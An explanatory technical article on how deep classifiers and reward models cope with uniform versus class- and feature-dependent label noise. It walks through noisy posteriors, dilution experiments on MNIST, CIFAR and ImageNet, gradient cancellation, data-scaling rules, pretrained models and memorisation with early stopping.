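# Robustness of deep networks to random versus structured label noise

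## Labels, classifiers and reward models: the terms needed

A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy from a training set in which almost 90% of the labels are wrong, as Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. Far fewer wrong labels can harm a network's accuracy if they follow a pattern. In *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020), a classifier of clothing pictures trained with 35% wrong labels reached 89% accuracy when the errors were random, but only 76% when the mislabeled garments resembled another class.

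Label noise means wrong labels in training data. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. Some of these errors come from inexpert crowd workers, or from software that takes a picture's label from the text around it. Others occur because the material is hard to label even for experts. The damage depends both on how many errors there are and on which examples have them. Reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's responses, have the same problem because the people who compare responses also make mistakes.

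### How a classifier learns from labels

In supervised classification a network learns from examples, each of which pairs an input x (a photograph, say) with a label naming one of c classes. Suppose there are three classes: wolf, husky and cat. For each photograph the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits o into probabilities q:

q_i = exp(o_i) / Σ_j exp(o_j)

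Exponentiating the logits makes them all positive, and dividing each result by their sum makes them add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for wolf, husky and cat become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The usual measure of how badly these probabilities fit the label is the cross-entropy loss. For one example, it is −log q_y, where q_y is the output probability of the recorded label. The loss for the photograph above is 0.41 if the recorded label is "wolf" and 1.41 if it is "husky" (with natural logarithms). The loss approaches zero as q_y approaches one, and grows without limit as q_y approaches zero. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss.

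The direction of those steps depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to each class's logit. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives this as the output probability of the class, minus 1 if the class is the recorded label. A "wolf" label on the example photograph therefore pushes the wolf logit up with a strength of 0.33 and the husky logit down with a strength of 0.24. The true class is not in the formula, so a wrong label pushes the logits exactly as a correct one would.

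Suppose the training set holds many near-identical photographs, 70% labelled "wolf" and 30% labelled "husky". The pushes on the wolf logit cancel when the output probability of wolf is 0.7. Cross-entropy therefore draws the outputs towards the frequencies of the recorded labels, whether or not those labels are correct. According to the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), the outputs match these frequencies exactly only with unlimited data and an unrestricted class of models, and in practice the mismatch can be large, especially for complex networks.

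After training, researchers measure test accuracy, the share of held-out examples on which the network's top answer matches the label. An example's clean label is the one it should have, and its noisy label is the one it carries in the training data, which may be wrong. A typical experiment starts from a carefully labelled dataset, deliberately corrupts the training labels and leaves the test labels clean, so test accuracy measures how often the network predicts the clean label.

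Test labels should stay clean because checking against corrupted ones can lead to choosing the worse network. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* shows this in its clothing experiments, which used a clean held-out set and a second one corrupted in the same way as the training set. With 35% random errors, the network matched 58% of the corrupted labels and 89% of the clean ones. With errors on look-alike garments, it matched 83% of the corrupted labels but only 76% of the clean ones.

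### The most probable label and the output probability

A classifier's answer is the class with the highest output probability. Two networks that output 0.51 and 0.99 for wolf give the same answer, and these answers have the same effect on test accuracy. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the answer alone a hard assignment and the full set of probabilities a soft one. It notes that people tend to blur the two, partly because they use models with soft outputs even when they only want the hard assignment.

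A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the real frequencies. It can be accurate but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* gives the example of a two-class model that always assigns probability 0.8 to the true class. Its accuracy is perfect, but its probabilities imply that one answer in five is wrong. Conversely, a model that always outputs 0.25 for each of four equally common classes is calibrated, but its probabilities are useless for telling the classes apart.

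The clean posterior is the probability of each true class given the input. The Bayes optimal classifier picks the class with the highest clean posterior for every input, and no other rule using the same inputs makes fewer mistakes on average. It still makes mistakes, however. If 80% of the animals that produce a certain blurred grey shape are wolves, it answers "wolf" for that shape and is wrong 20% of the time. Nobody knows the clean posterior for real photographs, so the Bayes optimal classifier is useful in theory as a standard of comparison, but not as a practical method.

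When the training labels contain errors, even a perfect learner can at best recover the noisy posterior, the probability of each recorded label given the input, instead of the posterior over true labels. If the same class is most probable under both, the errors don't change the best prediction, however much they distort the probabilities.

### Three kinds of label noise

In this literature, label noise need not be random. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines it as a difference between the observed label and the clean one, whatever the cause. An annotator who labels every wolf as a husky therefore produces label noise. Song and colleagues also list deliberate label-flipping attacks among its sources. The definitions below use probabilities, which can also describe a fixed rule if they are all 0 or 1.

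The noise rate ε is the fraction of training labels that are wrong. P(j | i, x) is the probability that an example with true class i and input x carries the recorded label j. This probability is needed to describe where the errors fall.

Under uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, this probability is a constant for all wrong labels:

P(j | i, x) = ε/(c − 1) for every wrong label j, and 1 − ε for the right one

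A bored annotator who labels some pictures at random makes errors of this sort. Conventions vary slightly between papers, which can confuse comparisons. Some experimenters draw the random label from all c classes, so a few of the random labels are correct by chance. The digit experiment did this with ten classes and 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one, so 11 of every 101 labels were correct.

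Under class-dependent noise, or asymmetric noise, the probability depends on the true class but on nothing else about the example:

P(j | i, x) = T(i, j)

The transition matrix T is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded label. Several methods for correcting label errors are based on it. A common example of asymmetric noise is wolves labelled as huskies: an annotator who knows little about dogs may mislabel 30% of the wolves and none of the cats. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) describes asymmetric noise as flips between similar-looking categories, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) likewise attributes it to systematic confusion between classes. The confused classes are usually similar, but the definition does not require this, and some experimenters fill the table with arbitrary numbers. In the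 extreme case, which Song and colleagues call pair noise, all mislabelled examples from a given class receive the same wrong label.

Class-dependent noise, taken literally, is a strange assumption because it gives a wolf in plain daylight the same chance of a "husky" label as a wolf half hidden by snow. Under feature-dependent (or instance-dependent) noise, P(j | i, x) changes with x, so two examples of the same class can have different chances of a wrong label, and no single table of probabilities can describe the errors for all inputs. Blurry photographs, for example, get more wrong labels than sharp ones. Islam and colleagues produced such errors on purpose by degrading images step by step and having a pool of classifiers label the results. As a picture of a dog loses contrast, the fur and snout fade until only a silhouette is left, and the most plausible label becomes "cat". Speckle that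 fills in the open top of a handwritten 4 makes it look like a 9.

Strictly speaking, the definitions are nested. Uniform noise is class-dependent noise with equal probabilities for all the wrong labels, and class-dependent noise is feature-dependent noise that ignores the input. In practice, people use each name only for noise that the simpler model doesn't cover. Structured noise includes both class-dependent and feature-dependent noise, but not uniform noise. All of these definitions assume that the true class is one of the available labels. If the labels are wolf, husky and cat, a photograph of a fox has no correct label. *Forget or Fine-tune?* lists this case separately as open-set noise.

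Given P(j | i, x), the noisy posterior follows from the clean one. In the formulation of Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, one adds up the ways in which a recorded label j can arise:

noisy posterior of j = Σ_i P(j | i, x) × clean posterior of i

A photograph might have a clean posterior of 0.80 for wolf, 0.15 for husky and 0.05 for cat. The table shows how two kinds of error change this posterior. The noise rate in the last row is for a training set in which a third of the images are wolves.

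| Posterior | Noise rate | Wolf | Husky | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Noisy, uniform errors | 30% | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Noisy, half of all wolves labelled "husky" | 17% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

With uniform errors, the probability of wolf drops by a quarter, but wolf is still the most probable label, so a classifier that learned the noisy posterior perfectly would still be correct. When half the wolves are labeled "husky", husky becomes the most probable label, even though the noise rate is only a little over half that of the uniform case. This problem can't be detected from the recorded labels alone, because label errors are not in general distinguishable from real overlap between classes, as Oyen and colleagues point out. A posterior of 0.40 to 0.55 could equally well describe a photograph that is hard to classify.

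With two classes, theorists often assume that the two flip probabilities (wolf to husky and husky to wolf, say) sum to less than 1 at every input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* imposes this condition on feature-dependent noise so that the recorded label stays informative about the true class. The condition does not guarantee that the most probable label stays the same. If half the wolves become huskies and no huskies become wolves, the sum is 0.5, but the most probable label still changes from wolf to husky for every photograph whose clean posterior for husky is strictly between 0 and 0.5.

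### Reward models and comparisons

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model, then use its scores as rewards when they train another language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each training example is a comparison, made up of a prompt, the response a person chose and the response that person rejected. Most developers turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.82. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5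 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

The training loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is cross-entropy with two classes. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimising it matches the predicted probabilities to the recorded human choices. The output probability matters more here than in classification because it determines how far apart the two responses' scores are, as well as which is higher. If errors in the comparisons lower the recorded share of people preferring response A from 82% to 70%, A still wins and accuracy would not change, but the fitted gap between the scores falls from 1.5 to about 0.85.

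A wrong label in this setting is a comparison recorded the wrong way round. The correct order of two responses is less settled than whether an animal is a wolf. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The clean label of a comparison therefore has to mean something like the choice a careful, well-informed judge would make. By that standard, an accidental click is a random flip, because its probability doesn't depend on what the responses contain. The textbook also mentions labellers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Their errors are feature-dependent noise, because they depend on the text of the responses.

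## Uniformly random wrong labels: what was measured and why the errors cancel

Networks tolerate uniform noise better than any other kind of label error. The errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, so the correct label can remain the most common even when most labels are wrong. Rolnick and colleagues measured how much uniform noise networks tolerate in practice, and later papers still build on their experiments.

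### Adding random labels without removing correct ones

Earlier experimenters usually replaced some of the correct labels in a fixed-size dataset with wrong ones. Adding noise therefore also reduced the number of correct labels, which made the two effects hard to separate. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept all n correctly labelled examples and added α randomly labelled ones for each, giving a training set of (1 + α)n examples with at least n correct labels. They left training otherwise unchanged, without filtering suspicious labels or using a special loss function.

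They used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). To compare them with other work, α has to be turned into a noise rate. A share α/(1 + α) of the labels is random, and a random label is right by luck once in c times, so

ε = (c − 1)/c × α/(1 + α)

This agrees with the conversion in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) for any experiment that redraws a given share of the labels at random. The table shows the best network at the highest noise level on each dataset. For ImageNet the measure is top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five most probable.

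| Dataset | Classes | Random labels per clean label (α) | Noise rate (ε) | Accuracy on clean test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 89.1% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | 83% | 70% (top-5) |

The choice of network mattered a good deal. On MNIST, a single-layer perceptron lost accuracy quickly as α rose, ending at about 40%. Networks with one to four hidden layers lost it more slowly. The 91% came from a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) held up better than convolutional networks of four and six layers. Rolnick and colleagues trained every network at several learning rates (the size of each training step) and kept the best rate for each noise level.

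At α = 100, each image appears in the training set 101 times, once with its correct label and 100 times with a label drawn at random from all ten. Picking the most frequent label for each image would give the right answer for only about one image in six, because the correct label appears 11 times on average and each wrong one 10 times, while each count varies by about 3 by chance. The network therefore has to combine evidence from different images of the same digit.

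Rolnick and colleagues tested directly whether reusing images affects accuracy. They trained a convolutional network on 2,500 correctly labelled digits and took the randomly labelled images either from those same 2,500 or, without repetition, from the rest of MNIST. Accuracy was essentially the same in both cases. MNIST is too small to run the version without repetition at α = 100, which would need 250,000 additional images.

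In another variant, the randomly labelled images came from outside the task. When they came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. White-noise images did not reduce accuracy at any level tested, plausibly because a network can easily tell white noise from photographs, so what it learns about the noise has little effect on how it classifies photographs. Datasets collected from the web contain many irrelevant images, and this evidence suggests that these do less harm than mislabelled images of the right categories.

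### Why the right label stays in front

Suppose a network learned the noisy posterior perfectly. Under uniform noise, the formula for it has only two parts: correct labels, and errors that happen to land on class j. Writing m*_j for the clean posterior of class j and m_j for the noisy one,

m_j = (1 − ε) m*_j + (ε/(c − 1)) (1 − m*_j)

and collecting the terms in m*_j gives the form that Oyen and colleagues use:

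m_j = m*_j (1 − cε/(c − 1)) + ε/(c − 1)

The last term is the same for every class, and the factor in brackets multiplies every class's clean probability equally. As long as this factor is positive, the classes keep their order. The gaps between them shrink in proportion to it, so the probabilities flatten. The factor reaches zero at

ε = (c − 1)/c

which is the tipping point. It is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for ImageNet's thousand.

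The photograph from the previous section, with clean probabilities of 0.80 for wolf, 0.15 for husky and 0.05 for cat, has its tipping point at a noise rate of two thirds. At 60% noise, the noisy probabilities are 0.380, 0.315 and 0.305, so wolf is still the most likely label. At two thirds, all three are equal and the labels carry no information. At 80%, they are 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39, so the order has reversed and cat is the most likely label. Someone who knows ε can also invert the formula to recover the clean probabilities, as long as the factor is not zero.

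In the MNIST experiment at α = 100, a clear image of a 7 is labeled "7" with probability 11/101 and given each wrong label with probability 10/101. The noise rate is therefore 89.1%, just under the tipping point of 90%. A network that classified every digit correctly would match only 10.9% of its training labels.

For this design the factor simplifies to 1/(1 + α), which is positive however large α becomes. Adding random labels from all c classes shrinks the lead of the right label but never removes it, so it cannot push a dataset past the tipping point. The experiment therefore measures how small a lead a network can detect, given enough data.

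Other experiments raised the noise rate past the tipping point. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial two-dimensional data with two to ten classes and 100 training points per class. For each number of classes, accuracy on clean labels stayed high until the noise rate came close to the predicted tipping point, then fell steeply. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, found the same drop at 50% noise for a two-class problem and at 90% for a small convolutional network on MNIST.

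Zhu and colleagues also proved a converse. The best answer survives for every possible dataset only if the errors fall evenly on the wrong classes at every input, at a rate below the tipping point. The rate may differ from one input to another. Evenness is necessary because when two classes are almost tied at an input, even a slight extra tendency towards one particular wrong label can put the wrong class in front.

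### How the wrong gradients cancel

A network is trained on batches of examples (128 at a time in most of these experiments), not on the noisy posterior itself. Each update uses the batch's average gradient to adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. At α = 100, a batch of 128 contains on average only slightly more than one label that is guaranteed to be correct. Rolnick and colleagues argued that training still works because the gradients from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up.

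To isolate this effect they asked what would happen with an infinitely large batch. The random labels then appear in exactly their expected proportions, and the loss for an example with right class y becomes

H_α = −(1/(1 + α)) log q_y − (α/(c(1 + α))) Σ_k log q_k

where q_k is the network's output probability for class k. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the correct label, scaled down. The second comes from the random labels and is smallest when all the output probabilities are equal. A network can be trained on this formula using only clean labels, which simulates any amount of uniform noise with no randomness in it. When Rolnick and colleagues did this on MNIST, with a convolutional network of two layers, accuracy did not fall as α increased.

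The derivative makes the cancellation visible. By the rule for cross-entropy in the previous section, with y_i equal to 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, the derivative of H_α with respect to the logit of class i is

(1/(1 + α)) (q_i − y_i) + (α/(1 + α)) (q_i − 1/c)

An untrained network gives every class a probability of roughly 1/c, so the second part is close to zero, leaving the gradient from clean labels divided by 1 + α. Rolnick and colleagues describe noise as shrinking the true gradient without changing its direction, which is accurate at the start of training but less so later. As the network becomes more confident, the second part pushes its probabilities back towards equality. The two parts balance when the right class has a probability of 11/101 and the others 10/101 each, so the network still predicts the right class, but with very little confidence.

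This pull towards equality depends on the loss function. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* deals with symmetric losses, which Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2015. For these, the losses over all c possible labels add up to a constant, whatever the network's output. Random labels contribute only that constant, so with unlimited data the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean labels. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, but it still keeps the classes in the right order, which is enough for accuracy.

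Since the infinite batch showed no loss of accuracy, the damage in the ordinary runs must come largely from incomplete cancellation in finite batches. Two other measurements fit this explanation. The MNIST network was more robust when trained with larger batches, over a range of 32 to 256 examples. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate fell as noise rose, and a rate of 1, which suited clean data, became unstable. Smaller steps average the gradients over more batches, so they have part of the effect of a larger batch. Rolnick and colleagues describe label noise as reducing the effective batch size.

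Eight years later, *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) measured this more directly by computing the gradients of individual examples in GPT-2, an early language model for which the "label" is the next word or word fragment in a text. The paper compared gradient directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gradients from clean examples had an average similarity of 0.52 to each other. Gradients from examples with random labels had a similarity of 0.001, both to each other and to the clean ones. At 50% corruption, doubling the batch from four examples to eight multiplied the summed clean gradient by 1.9 and the summed corrupted gradient by 1.45. Perfectly aligned gradients would grow by a factor of 2, and independent random ones by about 1.41.

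Peng and Jin took these measurements in only one layer of an untrained network, so the results describe the stage at which cancellation should work best. Their full training runs give some evidence that errors also cancel later in training. With half the labels corrupted, GPT-2 failed to converge at its usual batch size, and they had to make the batches twelve times as large.

### The price in data

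Random errors cancel reliably only over many examples. Suppose a dataset contains N near-identical pictures of a 7, labelled as in the MNIST experiment at α = 100. The label "7" leads any particular wrong label by N/101 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.46√N. With 100 pictures, the expected lead is 1 and the standard deviation is 4.6, so some wrong label will often be more common than "7". With 10,000 pictures, the expected lead is 99 and the standard deviation is 46, so "7" will usually be the most common label.

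The lead grows in proportion to the number of labels, N, while the variation grows only in proportion to √N. If the lead per label shrinks by a factor of 1 + α, the total number of labels has to grow by a factor of (1 + α)² to keep the ratio of lead to variation the same. Only one label in 1 + α is guaranteed correct, so the number of clean labels has to grow by a factor of 1 + α.

Zhu and colleagues reached the same scaling for learning in general. They define the relative signal strength κ, which measures how much of the most probable class's lead survives in the noisy posterior. Under uniform noise κ is just the factor derived above:

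κ = 1 − cε/(c − 1) = 1/(1 + α)

When this holds at every input, they show that no learning method can guarantee an excess error (the error beyond that of the Bayes optimal classifier) of smaller order than (1/κ)√(1/n), where n is the total number of labels. They also show that a learner that ignores the noise and makes as few mistakes as possible on the recorded labels achieves an excess error of about (1/κ)√(V/n), where V measures how rich its set of possible classifiers is. To keep the error fixed as κ falls, n must grow as 1/κ², which is (1 + α)². The second result assumes that the learner's set includes the best classifier for the noisy labels and that training finds the classifier in the set with the fewest mistakes on the recorded labels, but gradient descent on a deep network doesn't guarantee either condition.

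The number of clean labels needed in experiments is nevertheless close to this prediction. On MNIST, the convolutional network of Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. This is a fivefold increase, compared with the factor of 4.6 (51/11) expected if the number grew in proportion to 1 + α. The total number of labels rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23 against a predicted 21.5. They describe the growth in clean labels as slightly faster than linear, whereas the simple theory predicts linear growth. They also found that accuracy levelled off quickly once the network had enough data, so a dataset just below the threshold does much worse than one just above it, while a far larger one does only a little better.

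By this rule, a noisy dataset is roughly equivalent to a clean one with κ² times as many labels. The 6 million labels in the MNIST experiment at α = 100 were equivalent to about 600 clean ones. If labels in the ordinary 60,000-image training set were replaced until the same proportion, 89.1%, were wrong, the set would be equivalent to about six clean labels, fewer than one per digit. The result therefore depends on having a very large dataset as well as on the randomness of its errors. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct labels does more harm than gaining random ones.

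The two-class version of the rule is much older. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) cites work from 1988 and 1998 for the result that n labels with a flip rate of ε are worth n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones, which is the same formula with c = 2. The noisy labels are therefore worth 36% as many clean ones at a flip rate of 20%, and only 4% as many at 40%.

Subramanyam and colleagues also trained small language models on partly corrupted text and reported far milder damage than such theories predict. Their fitted loss depends on D^β Q^γ, where D is the amount of data and Q is the share of intact texts. Part of the gap arises because they compare γ (0.40 for language modelling, 0.17 for translation) with the theoretical exponent for the equivalent amount of clean data. The matching exponent in their formula is γ/β, which is 1.0 for language modelling and 0.7 for translation.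 With a fifth of the texts corrupted, the data kept 80% of its value in language modelling and 86% in translation, compared with 64% under the rule for uniform label errors among many classes. The remaining difference is not surprising, because they altered only half the words in each affected text.

### A guarantee for unlimited data

The arguments so far leave open whether a real network would learn the noisy posterior well enough to benefit. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that it would under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns a classifier that estimates the noisy posterior, without being given ε, and predicts the most probable label. If the noise is uniform with ε < (c − 1)/c and the estimator is L1-consistent, the classifier's error on clean labels approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier as the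 number of training examples goes to infinity.

An estimator is L1-consistent if the average absolute difference between the estimated and the true posterior, summed over the classes, shrinks to zero as the data grow. The proof is that the estimate converges to the noisy posterior, which ranks the classes in the same order as the clean one, so the most probable label is the same.

The argument depends mainly on the consistency assumption. Priebe and colleagues take it from earlier theorems about neural networks, some for networks with fewer parameters than training examples and one for networks with more, which requires a particular choice of starting weights, step size and number of steps. The assumption matters because the order of the classes survives the noise but helps only a method that finds it. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers into a stronger one, is very sensitive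 to uniform noise in its usual form, but a version that stops early enough to be consistent tolerates it.

For ten classes, the theorem covers noise rates up to 90%, whereas an earlier guarantee for networks with one hidden layer and early stopping held only up to 1/(4(c − 1)), or under 3%. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show how much data is needed. When Priebe and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell very slowly until close to the limit, although they had done nothing to make these networks consistent. They take this as a sign that an assumption weaker than consistency might be enough. Because the theorem assumes consistency, it doesn't strictly explain these experiments or those of Rolnick and colleagues.

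### Later tests and pretrained models

Peng and Jin came closest to repeating the dilution design with newer networks. They added up to one wrong label per correct label and lengthened training in proportion, so that each network processed the same number of correct labels. None of the added labels was correct by chance, so the noise rate at this ratio is exactly 50%. They trained an 18-layer residual network on the CIFAR datasets and a vision transformer (an image network built like a language model) on ImageNet, all from scratch.

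| Dataset | Accuracy, all labels correct | Accuracy, one wrong label per correct label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 73.8% | 74.8% |

On the full ImageNet, the noisy run scored slightly higher than the clean one, which Peng and Jin attribute to its longer training. When both runs had the same number of training steps, noise lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 71.1%. They attribute the robustness to the large amount of correct data, 1.28 million images. The number of classes can explain little of it, since κ at this noise rate is nearly the same for 100 classes as for 1,000.

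However, Peng and Jin drew new wrong labels throughout training instead of fixing them in advance. In 600 passes through ImageNet, each image carried its correct label about 300 times and any particular wrong label less than once on average. Even a network that treated every image separately could have found the right answer by counting how often each label appeared, which was nearly impossible in the MNIST experiment. The result is good evidence that random gradients cancel in a large modern network, but weaker evidence about real datasets, where a wrong label stays wrong on every pass and a network can eventually memorise it.

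Replacing labels leads to a steadier decline. In *TextTeacher* (2026), a smaller vision transformer lost accuracy on ImageNet at every step as the share of randomly replaced labels rose from zero to 50%. *LiLAW* (2025) tested a method that gives examples different weights on a hundred-class image task. Accuracy was about 81% with clean labels, 75% with half of them wrong and 71% with 70% wrong. A network can lose ten points far below the tipping point, which is 99% for a hundred classes, because the tipping point describes what is possible with unlimited data.

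Much recent work starts from pretrained models, which have already learned general features from other data. Training seems to be most robust when the noisy labels can't alter these features. Zhu and colleagues took features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. Its accuracy on CIFAR images stayed almost flat as uniform noise increased, while a 50-layer residual network trained from scratch on the same labels got steadily worse. Their error bound suggests this is partly because a linear classifier has a much smaller V than a deep network, so it needs fewer labels at any noise rate.

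Pretraining also helps when all of the network's weights are then trained on the noisy labels. In *Pre-train to Gain* (2025), networks that first learned from unlabelled images of the same kind as the task did better than networks that started from random weights, and their advantage grew with the noise rate. But *LiLAW* notes that adjusting all the weights of a pretrained model can still lead to severe overfitting to the noise.

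For language, the most detailed recent measurements come from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026). They fine-tuned a pretrained text model with 395 million parameters to choose among fixed options, such as which department should handle a message. Another language model wrote and labelled the 2,818 training examples, and Khan and Misri replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones. Accuracy was 86.9% with the original labels, 86.7% with 10% replaced, 83.5% with 20% and 78.1% with 40%. With 40% replaced, a simple classifier based on word and letter counts lost 19.5 points, against 8.7 for the pretrained model.

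Khan and Misri also trained the model on smaller sets without added noise, which allows a rough check of the κ² rule. Most of their questions have three to twelve options. For these, the rule predicts that data with 10% noise should be as useful as a clean set 72% to 79% of its size, and 75% of the original examples were enough for full accuracy. At 40% noise, it predicts the equivalent of about 450 to 900 clean examples. Clean sets of that size gave roughly 78% to 82% accuracy, in line with the measured 78.1%. At 20% noise, the rule predicts 49% to 61%, which is higher than Khan and Misri's estimates of 39% for the full set and 34% for half of it. They ran each noise level only once, and the estimates depend on a loosely fitted curve, so the difference may not mean much.

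The model's probabilities flattened in the same experiment. Without added noise, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 40% of the labels replaced, its average confidence was 54% and its accuracy 78%. Some of this gap comes from the final calibration step, for which Khan and Misri used equally noisy labels. But even a model that learned those labels perfectly would give the right option a probability of only 0.6.

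## Learning despite wrong labels versus memorising them

A network that can learn to recognise digits from mostly wrong labels can also memorise the wrong labels one by one, and it then makes many mistakes on new examples. The outcome depends largely on how long the network trains and on whether the wrong labels follow a pattern.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a random class and kept these labels fixed throughout training. They left the training settings unchanged. A convolutional network with 1.65 million weights matched 100% of the random training labels but only 9.8% of the test labels, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, but scored 86% on the test images. On ImageNet,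 a larger network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%.

Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The ability of networks to do this was a problem for learning theory, which had explained good test accuracy by limited capacity. On that account, a model too simple to fit arbitrary labels must have found a real regularity if it fits its training set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that networks this simple would have had a high training error on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 that is roughly 100,000 weights, far fewer than their networks had.

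In the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, networks could not memorise every label, because each digit image appeared with up to 101 conflicting labels and a network gives only one answer per image. In an ordinary dataset each image has a single label, so a large network can memorise every error. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, their networks still fitted the whole training set, and the final test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

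### Shared patterns come first

Networks tend to learn the rule before they memorise the exceptions, which resolves the apparent contradiction. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for a single pass over the data. With real data, the network classified many images correctly in almost every run, while with random labels the images differed much less in difficulty. If the network had stored each image separately, all the images would have been about equally hard to learn, so the result suggests that with real data it was using patterns shared by many images.

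Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on clean validation labels peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, and fell as it fitted the rest. As accuracy fell, the boundaries between classes became more intricate, so imperceptible changes to an image more often changed the predicted class. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the memorising of random labels but did little to hinder learning from real ones.

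The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains why networks learn from correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. Early in training, correct labels push in a common direction, while random errors largely cancel. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong and the shared features have raised the output probability of the right class to 0.6. A correctly labelled image pushes the right class's logit up with a strength of 0.4, and a mislabelled one pushes it down with a strength of 0.6. With 60 correct labels for every 40 wrong ones, these pushes cancel along the shared features. Training can then lower the loss further only by using details that distinguish one image from another, such as an odd background. The network starts memorising at this point, and the push is strongest on the mislabelled images.

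In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted their wrong labels. They also proved that a linear classifier can go through the same two phases, so the phases don't require depth. The proof assumes two tight clusters of points, a noise rate ε below 50%, and a ratio of input features to examples between 1 − ε and 1.

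Networks strongly tend to learn general patterns before memorising individual examples, but in a phenomenon called grokking, they memorise first and learn the general rule much later.

### Early stopping and small-loss selection

*DivideMix* (2020) measures the rise and fall for an 18-layer residual network trained for 300 passes over CIFAR-10. The random labels came from all ten classes, so a tenth of them were correct by chance.

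| Labels redrawn at random | Correct labels in the training set | Peak test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 55% | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| 80% | 28% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| 90% | 19% | 42.7% | 16.8% |

The final accuracy is close to the share of correct training labels. A learner that copied the label of the most similar training image for each new image would score about the same, because its answers would be right about as often as those labels. At its peak, the network is far more accurate than its labels because it is still averaging over many images.

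Early stopping means ending training near the peak. This requires held-out examples, but under uniform noise their labels need not be clean. If a is the accuracy on clean labels, the expected agreement with noisy ones is

(1 − ε)a + (ε/(c − 1))(1 − a)

which rises with a as long as the noise rate is below the tipping point. Both measures therefore peak at the same time, apart from sampling error. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, used noisy held-out labels in this way with BERT, a pretrained text model. On a news task with four topics, making 70% of the labels wrong cost only about 10 points of accuracy, although the tipping point is 75%.

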